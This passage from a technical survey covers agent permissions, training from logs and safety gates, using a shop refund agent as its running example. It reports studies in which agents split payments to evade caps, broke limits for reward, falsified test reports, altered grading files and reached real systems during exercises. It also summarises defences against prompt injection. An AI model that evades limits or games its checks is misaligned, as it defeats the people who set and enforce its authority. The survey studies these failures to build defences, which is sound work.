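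For an agent with restricted permissions, success filtering has a particular blind spot. It removes the runs in which the agent met a limit and failed, and keeps those in which it met a limit and found a way round. Suppose the shop's gate refuses a large refund in 1,000 conversations, and the agent responds in one of three ways:

| Response to the refusal | Conversations | Successes | Share after filtering |
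|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to staff | 700 | 420 | 80% |
| Apologise | 200 | 10 | 2% |
| Split the refund into smaller payments | 100 | 95 | 18% |

Splitting the payment defeats the purpose of the limit, but the customer was owed the money, so the reward is usually 1. Filtering raises the share of split payments from 10% to 18%. If the agent learned to copy these shares exactly, a second round would raise it to 26%. Sarukkai and colleagues observed a related amplification, in which databases built by the same procedure had noticeably different success rates, partly because early examples influenced which later runs succeeded.

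### Relabelling runs and trying alternatives

A failed run may still be useful for training. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to list every goal the agent actually achieved in each run. If the task was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, but the agent put a mug in the fridge, the run becomes a successful example of putting a mug in the fridge. The second model also marks which actions helped, and the training ignores the others. The method still cannot use runs in which the agent achieved no goal.

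Easy goals would dominate such a collection, so the method chooses each example with a weight of

(n/T)^0.8 · n,

where n is the number of useful actions and T is the total. A run with 10 useful actions out of 20 gets a weight of 5.7, while a perfect run of three actions gets 3.

In ALFWorld rooms that were absent from training, relabelling raised a fine-tuned model's success rate from 78.4% to 97.8%. With relabelling, 800 expert demonstrations produced a success rate of 83.6%, higher than ordinary fine-tuning produced with more than 3,200. The agent's possible actions and permissions were still the same as in training.

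Relabelling can only teach goals that the agent has reached. Li and colleagues found that tasks that involved examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, because the agent seldom completed one by accident. The agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at only 55% of these tasks. A goal that requires a forbidden action would never appear in the relabelled data. In the shop, a refused refund might be relabelled as an example of politely explaining the limit. The refused call did not help with that goal, so the training would ignore it and the agent would learn nothing from the refusal.

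The labels can also be wrong. A manual check of 200 relabelled runs found 20 errors. In one, the new label described the agent putting a tomato in the fridge, but the agent had cooled the tomato and never put it there.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) addresses the narrow coverage of expert logs by having the agent consider actions that the expert did not take. Its version for ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, starts with 14,506 expert decisions and uses them in two ways:

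- **Predicting results.** At each recorded state, the software picks three other available actions at random. The model learns to predict what follows from these actions and from the expert's.
- **Explaining choices.** The model proposes up to three alternatives of its own, then writes an explanation of why the expert's action is better. It learns from these explanations.

The first method would require about 43,500 extra actions, which would be easy to take in a simulator but difficult with real customers. It also uses only the actions available in each state. If the shop's gate were on, trying a $320 refund would teach the model to predict a refusal.

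The second method could do harm if a permission limit determined the expert's choice. Suppose the logged agent handed over the desk case only because it wasn't allowed to give a refund. If the model is asked why handing over was better than a refund, it might write that large claims are usually fraudulent. It would then learn an invented fact about customers, which could still affect its behaviour after the limit is removed. The shop could reduce this risk by including the limit in the prompt, so that the model can give the real reason.

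### The same rules with new tools

An agent that can explain a rule may still break it once it has the tools to do so. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests and rules, with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several transfers.

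Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18% of cases of any type. With the tool, they often attempted or completed a forbidden transfer:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 0% |
| Describes the transfer as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
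| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer. Without the tool, the model refused and cited the limit. When it had the tool and nothing enforced the limit, it split the payment into two $1,000 transfers, although nobody had suggested this. The shop's agent could split a $320 refund in the same way if its gate checked each payment separately.

The comparison is imperfect because it measures what a model writes in one condition and what it does in the other. Both models are also several generations old, so the rates are poor predictions for current agents. Still, the study shows that text-only tests can miss violations that appear when a model gets a tool. A log made before the shop supplied a refund tool could miss violations for the same reason.

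### When breaking a limit earns more reward

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied how training changes whether an agent keeps to its permissions when breaking them gives it an advantage. The agent learned by acting in simulated workplaces, so the study did not test learning from fixed logs. The agent's instructions included the limits, but no gate blocked the forbidden actions.

Let c be the limits in force, C(c) the set of runs that respect them, and V(τ) the task reward of run τ minus a fixed baseline. Shen built tasks with two properties:

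1. At least one run in C(c) completes the task with V(τ) ≥ 0.
2. The best run outside C(c) earns more than the best run inside it:

   max_{τ∈C(c)} V(τ) < max_{τ∉C(c)} V(τ).

For example, an agent might have ten computing jobs, each worth a reward of 0.1, and need to complete at least five. It can do four itself and is allowed to pay an outside service to do three more. It can complete the task honestly for a reward of 0.7, but it would get 1.0 by sending the service three more jobs than it is allowed to. The extra jobs do get done, so a reward that measures work accurately still favours the violation.

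For each task, software ran an honest solution and a forbidden one to confirm both properties. If the best honest reward was too hard to calculate, an upper bound on it was enough, as long as the forbidden run earned more than that bound. Shen could then count "profitable violations", runs that broke a limit and earned more than any honest run could.

The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. The training method runs each task several times and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. One version of the agent trained on the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point for any run that contained a violation, even if the agent later put things right. In the main test, both versions and the original model used an outside service with a limited number of requests:

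| Result over 48 runs | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Completed with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work under the loose limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent more capable but less compliant. A developer who tested it only with the loose limit would have seen almost perfect work and no sign of the lower compliance. Some violations appeared only after training. In nine cases where the original model had broken no limit in four attempts each, a model trained on the task reward broke one in 32 of 36 attempts.

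In another task, the agent had to repair software and publish test evidence, but it could falsify its score by publishing an old report instead. After the agent was trained on the task reward, its reported score approached the maximum while it did less real repair. The number of runs with violations rose from 1 of 48 to all 48.

#### A minority of conflicting tasks

Real training data may contain only a few conflict tasks, in which breaking a limit benefits the agent. Shen therefore mixed conflict tasks with ordinary ones, in which the agent had permission for everything it needed. After equal amounts of training, an agent trained on 25% conflict tasks committed violations that benefited it in 18.8% of the restricted runs with the outside service, compared with 81.3% for an agent trained only on conflict tasks.

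The difference did not last when training with the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates. The rate then reached 97.9% (47 of 48 runs), and 83.3% on a second task, dividing a budget across several periods. The training had used 2,048 runs, about 500 of which contained a conflict. A check early in training would have made the mixture look far safer than it turned out to be.

Filtering a fixed log for successful runs could create a similar pressure. If the shop's limit was stated only in the instructions, a filter based on reward would keep the runs that earned more by breaking it.

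#### The penalty

A penalty of λ changes which run is best if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the limit:

λ > max_{τ∉C(c)} V(τ) − max_{τ∈C(c)} V(τ).

In the example with ten jobs, the difference is 0.3, so a penalty of 1 is more than enough. But Shen could detect every violation automatically. If the shop caught only half, its penalty would need to exceed 0.6 to have the same effect on average.

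The penalty worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break the limits. After an agent trained on the task reward was trained further with the penalty, it still broke the limits in 34 of 48 runs with the outside service, compared with 44 after further training without the penalty. An agent trained with the penalty from the start broke them in 4 of 48. The training and test cases differed, but the gap suggests that the habit is easier to prevent than to remove.

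#### Looser limits and new kinds of rule

A penalised agent might simply avoid the outside service, as the agent in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* avoided the calendar tool. Shen tested for this by giving the agent the same job under a strict limit and a loose one. In one pair of runs, the agent made 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the loose one, and its score rose from 0.708 to the maximum of 1.000 with no violation. In 94% of the 48 runs with the loose limit, the agent used the extra allowance without a violation.

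The behaviour also carried over to limits and wordings that were new to the agent. Across 288 restricted runs with three sizes of allowance, the penalised agent committed one profitable violation, compared with 135 for the agent trained on the task reward. When each account had its own allowance instead of sharing a single total, the counts were 3 and 75 out of 96, respectively.

The hardest tests involved rules that changed during a task. In one, the agent prepares a product for release and obtains a passing test report. The owner then revises the testing rule, and a later review changes the conditions for approval. The product is still correct, but the old report and approval no longer allow the agent to release it. None of the agents had trained on such tasks. The table shows how often they finished without a violation:

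| Unseen tasks | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules for evidence and approval (32 tasks) | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with permission for outside services withdrawn and restored (32 tasks) | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Changing rules in a public-service setting (24 tasks) | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |

The agent trained on the task reward scored 53.1%, and the penalised agent scored 89.1%. Part of that gap exists because training on the task reward made the agent worse than the original model, which scored 67.2%. The penalised agent still failed almost half the time when permissions and evidence rules changed together. But it learned about resource limits and became better at following rules about evidence, which a habit of making fewer requests would not fully explain.

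The experiment depended on conditions that a shop might not have. Every task had an honest solution, the instructions stated the limits, and the software could check the whole run. The agent could also break those limits without causing harm and learn from the penalty. A larger model might respond differently.

### Does reachable come to mean allowed?

Developers often train agents in sandboxes where nothing the agent can reach matters outside. This protects other systems, but it could teach the agent that any action that works is allowed. The possible cases are:

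| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The action works | Common in training | Missing from training |
| The software blocks it | Rare, as in an outage | Common in training |

A rule of doing what is authorised and a rule of doing whatever works differ only when an unauthorised action would work. In a sandbox without such cases, an agent would earn the same reward under either rule. A strict gate has a similar effect, because it blocks every forbidden call. If refusals carry no penalty and an uncertain call sometimes works, the agent does better by trying every time than by asking first. It may then keep doing so in a system whose gate fails to block some forbidden calls.

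This argument shows that the training data would be consistent with the wrong lesson, but not that a model will learn it. Pretraining may already have taught the model that being able to do something doesn't mean it has permission to do it.

The closest real case is a set of four incidents, assessed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which its models gained access to outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network and partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. It could evidently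 take authorisation into account, but it almost never questioned its assumption on its own.

Other evidence suggests different causes. A second model continued in most reruns even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning combined with a willingness to cause harm for the sake of the task. It searched its training records and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The bias did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it.

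Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that let it cheat for reward. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of the company's released models. But cheating earned reward in these tasks, so the experiment does not show what a model learns from a sandbox in which everything it can reach is harmless.

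In October 2026, Anthropic gave a third explanation when it reported a wider set of unintended actions on real websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that when the model could not finish the task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, the instructions listed several forbidden steps but not the one the model took. Persistence and the belief that anything reachable is allowed would often lead to the same action, so a record of the agent's actions may not show which was the cause.

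Shen's 25% mixture comes close to testing the hypothesis, because most of its training tasks allowed the agent to use everything it needed, but the remaining tasks rewarded violations. A direct test would train one copy of a model only on tasks where every working action is authorised, and a second copy on those tasks plus others in which a forbidden action works but brings a penalty. Neither copy would earn more by breaking a rule. If the first copy then used working but forbidden tools more often than both the second copy and the original model, that would support the hypothesis. None of these studies made that comparison.

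Anthropic advises developers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong and the agent can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and the agent has to guess whether the limit still holds or whether the internet it sees is real.

### Attaching conditions to learned skills

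Some developers store what an agent learns as separate written rules and procedures, so they can record where each lesson applies. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares failed and successful runs to find a correction, then saves it as a rule, a procedure or a small helper agent. Each saved skill includes a condition for using it and links to the runs that support it. If the runs do not support the same condition, the system saves nothing.

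Before adding a skill, the software tests whether the skill works as described and then replays two sets of tasks. The skill must raise the total score on the first set, which contains tasks like the ones that failed, without lowering the score on any task in the second. The second set includes successful runs and cases that resemble the failures but need no change. In the shop, a skill for damaged goods would also have to leave correct answers about late deliveries unchanged.

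On TravelPlanner, which asks agents to plan trips within a budget and other constraints, the system succeeded in 80.6% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the best competing system. Removing the replay test lowered success by 16.1 percentage points. Skills also improved results in all 25 tests in which Qiu and colleagues moved them to another set of tasks, but the average gain was smaller when the new tasks were in a different field (7.0 points) than when they were in the same one (14.2 points).

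The conditions describe when a skill is useful, but the agent may still lack permission to use it. The agent may also keep using a skill after its permissions change. Under a $200 limit, for example, the shop's agent might learn to offer $200 for any broken item that costs more. If the limit rose to $400, the agent would still offer only $200 for a broken $320 desk, even though it could now offer the full price. Replaying old conversations with the old limit would not reveal the problem. The shop could store the version of the permission rule with each skill and retest the skill when the rule changes. Qiu and colleagues limit their guarantee to the cases the software has replayed.

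### When the recording lacks the evidence

Filtering and replay both depend on knowing whether a run succeeded, and an agent's own report is poor evidence of that. The agent may report that it saved a file when the save failed without a warning. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for agents that operate computers. The verifier can abstain when it lacks evidence.

The verifier lists the task's requirements and then looks for evidence on each, for example by reading a file or enlarging part of a screenshot. It marks every requirement as met, unmet or unknown. It can use the agent's message that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as proof. If a necessary requirement is unknown and none is unmet, the verifier gives no verdict.

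In three tests, the verifier could inspect the computer after the agent finished. The table compares this verifier with a language model that judged each run from the final screenshot. A false acceptance is a failed run that the judge accepted as a success.

| Test | False acceptances by the simple judge | False acceptances by VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
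| Android phone | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

A developer who used the verifier to filter runs by success would have far fewer failed runs in the training data but would lose some good ones. The verifier also used more computing power than the simpler methods.

VeriCUA's advantage was smaller when it had only a recording. On a set of web tasks, it judged runs correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the best alternative. It could not settle 23% of the runs and used a language model's initial judgement for those. A developer who builds a training set this way should keep the "unknown" label on those runs, because the final verdicts alone don't show which successes are supported by evidence.

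In one comparison, the verifier could decide 33% of the web runs from screenshots alone, and 75% when the recording also contained the text and structure of each page. Overall accuracy was 80% in both cases.

Leaving out the undecided runs creates its own selection problem. A refund leaves a clear entry in the shop's accounts, whereas an explanation that the customer accepted may leave no record. A training set of confirmed successes could therefore contain too many refunds and too few explanations, and an agent trained on it could learn to give refunds too readily.

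An agent can complete a task successfully without permission, so the shop could add permission as a separate requirement with the same three labels. For a $150 refund, the shop would mark the requirement as met if the log contains an approval and unmet if it contains a rejection. If the log has no approval records, the shop would mark it as unknown, even if the customer received the right amount.

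## Widening an agent's permissions step by step

Suppose the shop's gate still blocks every refund above $50, and the manager is thinking of raising the limit to $60. The agent has paid 10,000 smaller refunds with few mistakes. That is good evidence for keeping the $50 limit but weak evidence for raising it, because the gate blocked all the refunds between $50 and $60. The shop wants evidence about those refunds before it allows them, but the agent can't produce any while they are blocked. The shop therefore needs either an assumption about refunds above $50 or some new cases in that range.

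### Guards built from past runs

Some recent systems turn the record itself into a limit, by allowing whatever resembles past behaviour and stopping the rest. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, do this to defend agents against instructions that attackers plant in emails and files. Their software records where each argument of a tool call came from, such as the user's request or a document that outsiders can write to. It then checks each call in up to three stages:

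1. A classifier trained on earlier runs allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. If the call is ambiguous, the software compares sensitive values, such as account numbers, with those in earlier legitimate runs.
3. If the call is still undecided, a language model compares it with the user's request.

Sequeira and colleagues built the guard from a collection of 5,380 runs by seven kinds of agent. They tested it first on held-out runs from that collection, then on runs from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and the more open-ended AgentDyn.

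| Test runs | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the same collection | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| From the two other benchmarks | 64.4% | 90.9% |

On the unfamiliar runs, the guard still blocked most attacks, but it also stopped more than a third of the legitimate work. Some of these tasks needed new sequences of tools. In others, the agent had to get details such as the payee from a document because the user hadn't given them, which was rare in the runs used to build the guard. A version that used hand-written patterns instead of the trained classifier did better, allowing 79.1% of legitimate runs. The headline figures for these benchmarks are higher, with 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but the researchers fitted and tested that guard on the same runs, so these figures don't show how well it would handle new tasks.

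Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, use past runs more loosely. They sort past requests into categories and list the tools that agents used for each. They also set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed, each at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. The software blocks any tool not on the list. If a run crosses a threshold, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. A threshold of 20 calls would become 30, then 45.

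The software also enforces limits that it extracts from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a maximum sum. On AgentDyn, these limits accounted for most of the protection:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| The same, plus the tool list | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| The same, plus the thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% |

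On a harder benchmark covering 14 fields, the complete system reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% and slightly raised the share of tasks completed under attack. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs representative past runs for each category. If a request fits no category, the software allows every available tool and applies the highest thresholds from the other categories. The limits based on past runs are therefore loosest for unfamiliar requests, whereas *Agent-Sentry* tends to block them.

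Both teams learned from agents that worked without the guard. If a company regularly rebuilt its guard from guarded runs, its limits could shrink. For example, if a guard stops every run above the 95th percentile, and each new threshold is set at the 95th percentile of the remaining runs, then after ten rounds the guard would allow only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the original runs. *RATION*'s limits should shrink less, because it lets agents continue after a warning.

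### Keeping the gate out of the learner's reach

The opposite problem can arise when an agent's successful runs define what its guard treats as normal, because the agent's own behaviour then gradually sets its limits. The design by Qin and colleagues, whose experiment on refusal histories was described earlier, prevents this by separating what the agent learns from what it may do.

Their gate judges an action by its effects, such as reading a secret, sending data over a network or changing a policy file. The operator grants some of these effects, and together they form the authority ceiling, ℓ. The gate allows a proposed action π in a situation σ only if

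A(π,σ) ⊑ ℓ,

where A is the verifier's estimate of everything the action might do, and ⊑ means "uses no authority beyond". An effect can also have ordered levels, so a shop could grant refunds of up to $50 without granting larger ones. The verifier has to consider combinations too. An agent may have permission to read customer records and permission to send emails, but sending the records by email is a further effect that the operator may not have granted.

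The central rule is that no learned part of the system can write to the ceiling, the gate's code or the store of the operator's signatures. Learning can change only what the agent proposes. Under this rule, Qin and colleagues prove that over n checks

P(any executed action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

The first term in the bound is the probability that the verifier underestimates an action's effects at least once. The second covers software faults that let an action bypass the gate, and the third covers forgery of the cryptographic code that identifies the current limits. The bound holds because the gate allows only actions whose estimated effects lie within the ceiling, so an executed action can exceed the ceiling only through one of these three failures. The agent's beliefs about its limits don't appear in the bound, so learning a completely wrong rule doesn't change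 its authority, though it may waste time on refused proposals or avoid actions it is allowed to take.

The system needs the operator's signature to raise the ceiling on an agent's permissions, but not to lower it. An update that adds one permission counts as raising the ceiling, even if it removes ten others.

The first term grows with the number of calls. If the verifier wrongly allows one call in a million, δ_A is at most 1% over 10,000 calls, but over a million calls the bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

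Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small language models that had to repair faulty code. Without the gate, the models tried to alter the files used to grade them in 27% and 31% of runs, and on each model's hardest task they tried every time. With the gate on, no forbidden change went through. The researchers also tested several versions of the verifier with 32 attempts to deceive it. The simplest version, which looked at names, wrongly allowed 24, and the strongest allowed none. Even if the 32 attempts were a random sample of all possible ones, the strongest version's true error rate could be as high as 9% at 95% confidence.

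The theorem requires a verifier whose probability of underestimating an action is small and known. Nobody has one for open-ended actions such as arbitrary shell commands and generated programs, and Qin and colleagues point out that a perfect verifier for a fully open set of actions is mathematically impossible. Checking that a refund is below $50 is easy by comparison. The theorem also takes the ceiling as given, so it can't be used to decide whether the limit should be $50 or $60.

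### Expanding a region already known to be safe

Safe exploration means choosing new trials near cases that earlier results have shown to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for single decisions. It looks for the best option while trying only those it can already classify as safe, and the researchers applied it to film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the idea to agents that have to travel from one state to another, such as a rover on unknown terrain.

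The extended algorithm, SafeMDP, assigns each state an unknown safety score, which must stay above a threshold h. It assumes that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the same kind of smoothness assumption that earlier methods used to extrapolate from a log. The difference is that SafeMDP collects new measurements as it goes. Each round has five steps:

1. Use the measurements so far to calculate a range for every state's score. The ranges come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for places it has not measured.
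2. Classify a state s as safe if a known safe state s′ is close enough, which means that l(s′) − L · distance(s,s′) ≥ h, where l(s′) is the bottom of the range for s′.
3. Keep only the states that the agent can reach from the previous safe region in one step, and from which it can get back without leaving the states classified as safe.
4. Among these, find the ones where a good measurement would allow the region to grow, and pick the most uncertain.
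5. Travel there by a safe route, measure the score and start again.

The algorithm stops when no measurement could enlarge the region or when the remaining uncertainty is small. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it explores everything it can reach safely without entering an unsafe state.

In the shop, the score could be based on the fraud rate, which must stay below 5%. In the earlier example, the shop could raise its limit to at most $75, based on a confidence range for the fraud rate at $50 and an assumed rise of at most 0.1 percentage points per dollar. Now it can try 100 refunds of about $75. If none is fraudulent, the rate there is below 3% at 95% confidence, which extends the safe region to $95. If one of the next 100 refunds, at about $95, is fraudulent, the upper bound there is 4.7%, and the region grows only to $98. The steps get smaller as the upper bound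 approaches the break-even rate. Each bound also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so after three rounds, including the first bound at $50, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 15%.

All of this fails if fraud jumps for refunds above $50, because the first trial would already be unsafe. The algorithm also can't cross an unsafe gap. If refunds of $100 to $110 attracted fraud but larger ones did not, it would never reach the safe range above $110.

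The requirement that an agent must have a way back is particularly relevant to software agents. An agent that moves a file to another folder can usually move it back, but if it erases the only copy, it can't return to the earlier state, so SafeMDP would normally exclude that action. The algorithm also needs a finite list of states, an exact map of where each action leads and at least one state that is safe from the start. A coding agent lacks the first two in a usable form, though it may have the third.

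### A shield that changes as data arrive

A shield computed from a fixed log becomes less strict if someone adds data, but the earlier method had no way to collect any. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put data collection and the shield into one loop. The developer supplies a map of which states can follow each action, and the agent's experience supplies the probabilities:

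1. Estimate a range for every transition probability from the data so far.
2. Compute a shield that allows an action if, in the worst case within these ranges, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, allow those within one percentage point of the safest.
3. Let the agent learn for 1,000 runs. At each step it takes the best action that the shield allows, except that 5% of the time it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids.
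4. Add the results to the data and go back to the first step.

The agent makes random choices because the shield can't distinguish actions that the data show to be risky from actions with too little data. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

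The table shows how often the final policy ended in an unsafe state, averaged over 100 repetitions:

| Environment | Task | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep clear of another plane that changes height at random | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Walk around a predator | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals without falling into holes | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a richer, riskier one | 0.0% |
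| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 3.9% |

Without a shield, the agent ended up unsafe in 40.1% of runs at the crossroads and 99.2% near the gravity well. Shielding made the agent safer near the gravity well, but its average reward there was only 8.27, compared with 19.86 for a shield that used the true probabilities.

In the aircraft task, the shield missed its 5% target. It rarely found an action that met the target, so it mostly used the fallback rule. It also favoured routes the agent had often taken, because more data had narrowed their ranges, and kept the agent on them even if a less familiar route might have been safer. More frequent updates made this worse, with 12.9% of runs unsafe when updates came every 250 runs, compared with 7.0% when they came every 2,000. Near the gravity well, more frequent updates led to fewer unsafe runs, so no single schedule was best.

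The outcome can also depend on how far ahead the shield looks. At the crossroads, a shield that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, while one that looked 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road. Similarly, a permission can look harmless in a test that ends before its consequences appear, as when a shop discovers a fraudulent refund a month later.

The random exploration makes this loop unsuitable for a live system with strict limits, because the agent ignores the shield about five times in a run of 100 steps. That is harmless in a simulator, but an agent with access to real payments could send money to anyone. The shop would want to choose its trials more carefully and limit the losses they could cause.

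### Longer stretches without supervision

Permissions can also grow in another direction, by letting an agent take more steps before anyone checks its work. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, developed a method for tasks in which a reliable but slow program, called the solver, could choose every action. A faster system that nobody has to trust, such as a language model, drafts the next few actions instead. The loop has four steps:

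1. The proposer drafts K actions.
2. A verifier simulates them in order and discards everything from the first action that would break a hard limit.
3. The software takes the longest remaining sequence that is not too expensive, and the system executes it.
4. If no part of the draft passes, the solver chooses one action. Then the loop starts again.

A sequence of k actions is cheap enough if

g + V(s_k) ≤ (1 + τ) · V(s₀),

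where g is what the sequence costs, V is the estimated cost of finishing the task from a given state, s₀ and s_k are the states before and after the sequence, and τ is the tolerance. Suppose the remaining cost is 100 and τ is 0.04. If the first three actions cost 20 and leave 83, the total is 103 and they pass. If adding a fourth brings the cost to 27 and leaves 80, the total is 107, so the system executes only three.

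In the main experiments, the task was to charge and discharge a household battery. One language model, Gemma-4-12B, broke the battery's limits in 98% of runs when its actions went straight to the battery. With the verifier in place, it never broke them, and using the model still avoided 66.7% of the calls to the solver.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small neural network on one season and tested it on 18 days from another, repeating the test with five versions of the network. They compared it with a proposer based on forecasts:

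| Proposer | Solver calls saved | Average cost compared with the solver | Days cheaper than the solver | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 57.4% | 8.2% lower | 12 of 18 | 0 |
| Neural network | 76.2% | 13.7% lower | 15 of 18 | 0 |

The proposers could beat the solver because they committed to several steps at once, while the solver was short-sighted and replanned at every step. This is good evidence that the network's drafts remained useful in a new season. The absence of violations is less informative, because a battery's limits are the same in summer and winter and the verifier uses their exact values, so any proposer would have had no violations.

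A shop has only part of what this method needs. Software can check exactly whether a refund is below $50 and goes to the card that paid for the order, and staff could take the place of the solver. However, no program can determine by simulation whether a customer is telling the truth. The method could therefore let the agent handle more of a conversation before a person reviews it, but it provides no evidence for raising the refund limit.

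### A staged trial for refunds

To learn about refunds between $50 and $60, the shop can let the agent pay a random sample of them. Suppose the shop receives 600 such claims a month. For each claim, software gives the agent a 5% chance of being allowed to pay it if the agent judges it valid. Otherwise, the shop handles the claim as before. If the agent judges nearly all the claims valid, this gives about 30 trial refunds a month. The log records the 5%, so these refunds now have a known, positive probability, and importance weighting can use them by counting each one 20 times.

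The shop also needs a cap on its losses. The gate should add up the confirmed frauds and all trial refunds that still await an audit, and pause the trial whenever another payment would take the total above $1,800. Unaudited refunds have to count because the audits take thirty days, and the shop could lose a lot of money in that time. The cap allows 30 outstanding refunds of $60. If every claim were fraudulent, the shop would lose $1,800 and the trial would stop. The cap also affects how long the trial takes. With thirty-day audits, 300 refunds need at least ten months. If the audits took a week, the shop could pay 20% of the claims and finish in less than three months.

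Suppose the audits find no fraud in the 300 refunds. If the cases are independent and the true fraud rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% that is 0.049, so a rate above 1% would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. In general, if n cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). That upper bound is about 10% for 30 clean cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

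Requiring zero frauds would be too strict, however. Among small refunds, 2% are fraudulent. At the same rate here, the shop would expect six frauds in 300, and the chance of finding none would be 0.2%. The shop only needs to know that the rate is below the break-even point of 5%. Finding eight or fewer frauds in 300 would show this at 95% confidence, and if the true rate were 2%, the shop would get such a result about 85% of the time. The manager should set both the sample size and the limit of eight in advance, because checking every week and stopping as soon as the result looked good would make it too easy to pass by luck.

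Even 300 refunds without a single fraud would leave several questions open:

- **The top of the range.** The 1% is an average. If only a tenth of the refunds were between $59 and $60, the fraud rate among those could still be almost 10%.
- **Larger refunds.** The trial contains no $61 refund, so anything above $60 needs another trial or an assumption.
- **Missed frauds.** If the audits catch only half of all frauds, the true rate could be as high as 2%.
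- **Linked cases.** Ten claims from one group of fraudsters are closer to one case than to ten, so the real sample may be smaller than it looks.
- **Changed behaviour.** During the trial, an invented $59 claim has a 5% chance of entering the scheme, worth $2.95 on average. Once the limit is $60 for everyone, it could be worth the full $59.

A larger trial won't solve the last problem, because the trial itself keeps the incentive for fraud low. The shop could raise the share of claims in stages, from 5% to 20% and then to 50%, and watch whether fraud increases. It should keep auditing a random sample after raising the limit.

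### More authority, more tests

The same arithmetic can help to set test requirements for different degrees of independence. Tuan and Sanyal, whose framework for testing company agents lists permissions separately from safety properties, define four autonomy levels. They require each level to pass more test scenarios than the one below, with a higher pass mark. This is a design rule, and the developer has to choose the numbers. The last two columns give one possible choice, based on the rule of three:

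| Level | What the agent may do | Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest actions, with a person approving each one | 5% | 60 |
| L1 | Propose a plan, with a person approving the plan | 1% | 300 |
| L2 | Act within its limits and ask when unsure | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| L3 | Act alone within its limits and report afterwards | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Skipping the tests for L0 would be risky even though a person approves everything, because most testers in the study of permission prompts described earlier let a plainly dangerous command through.

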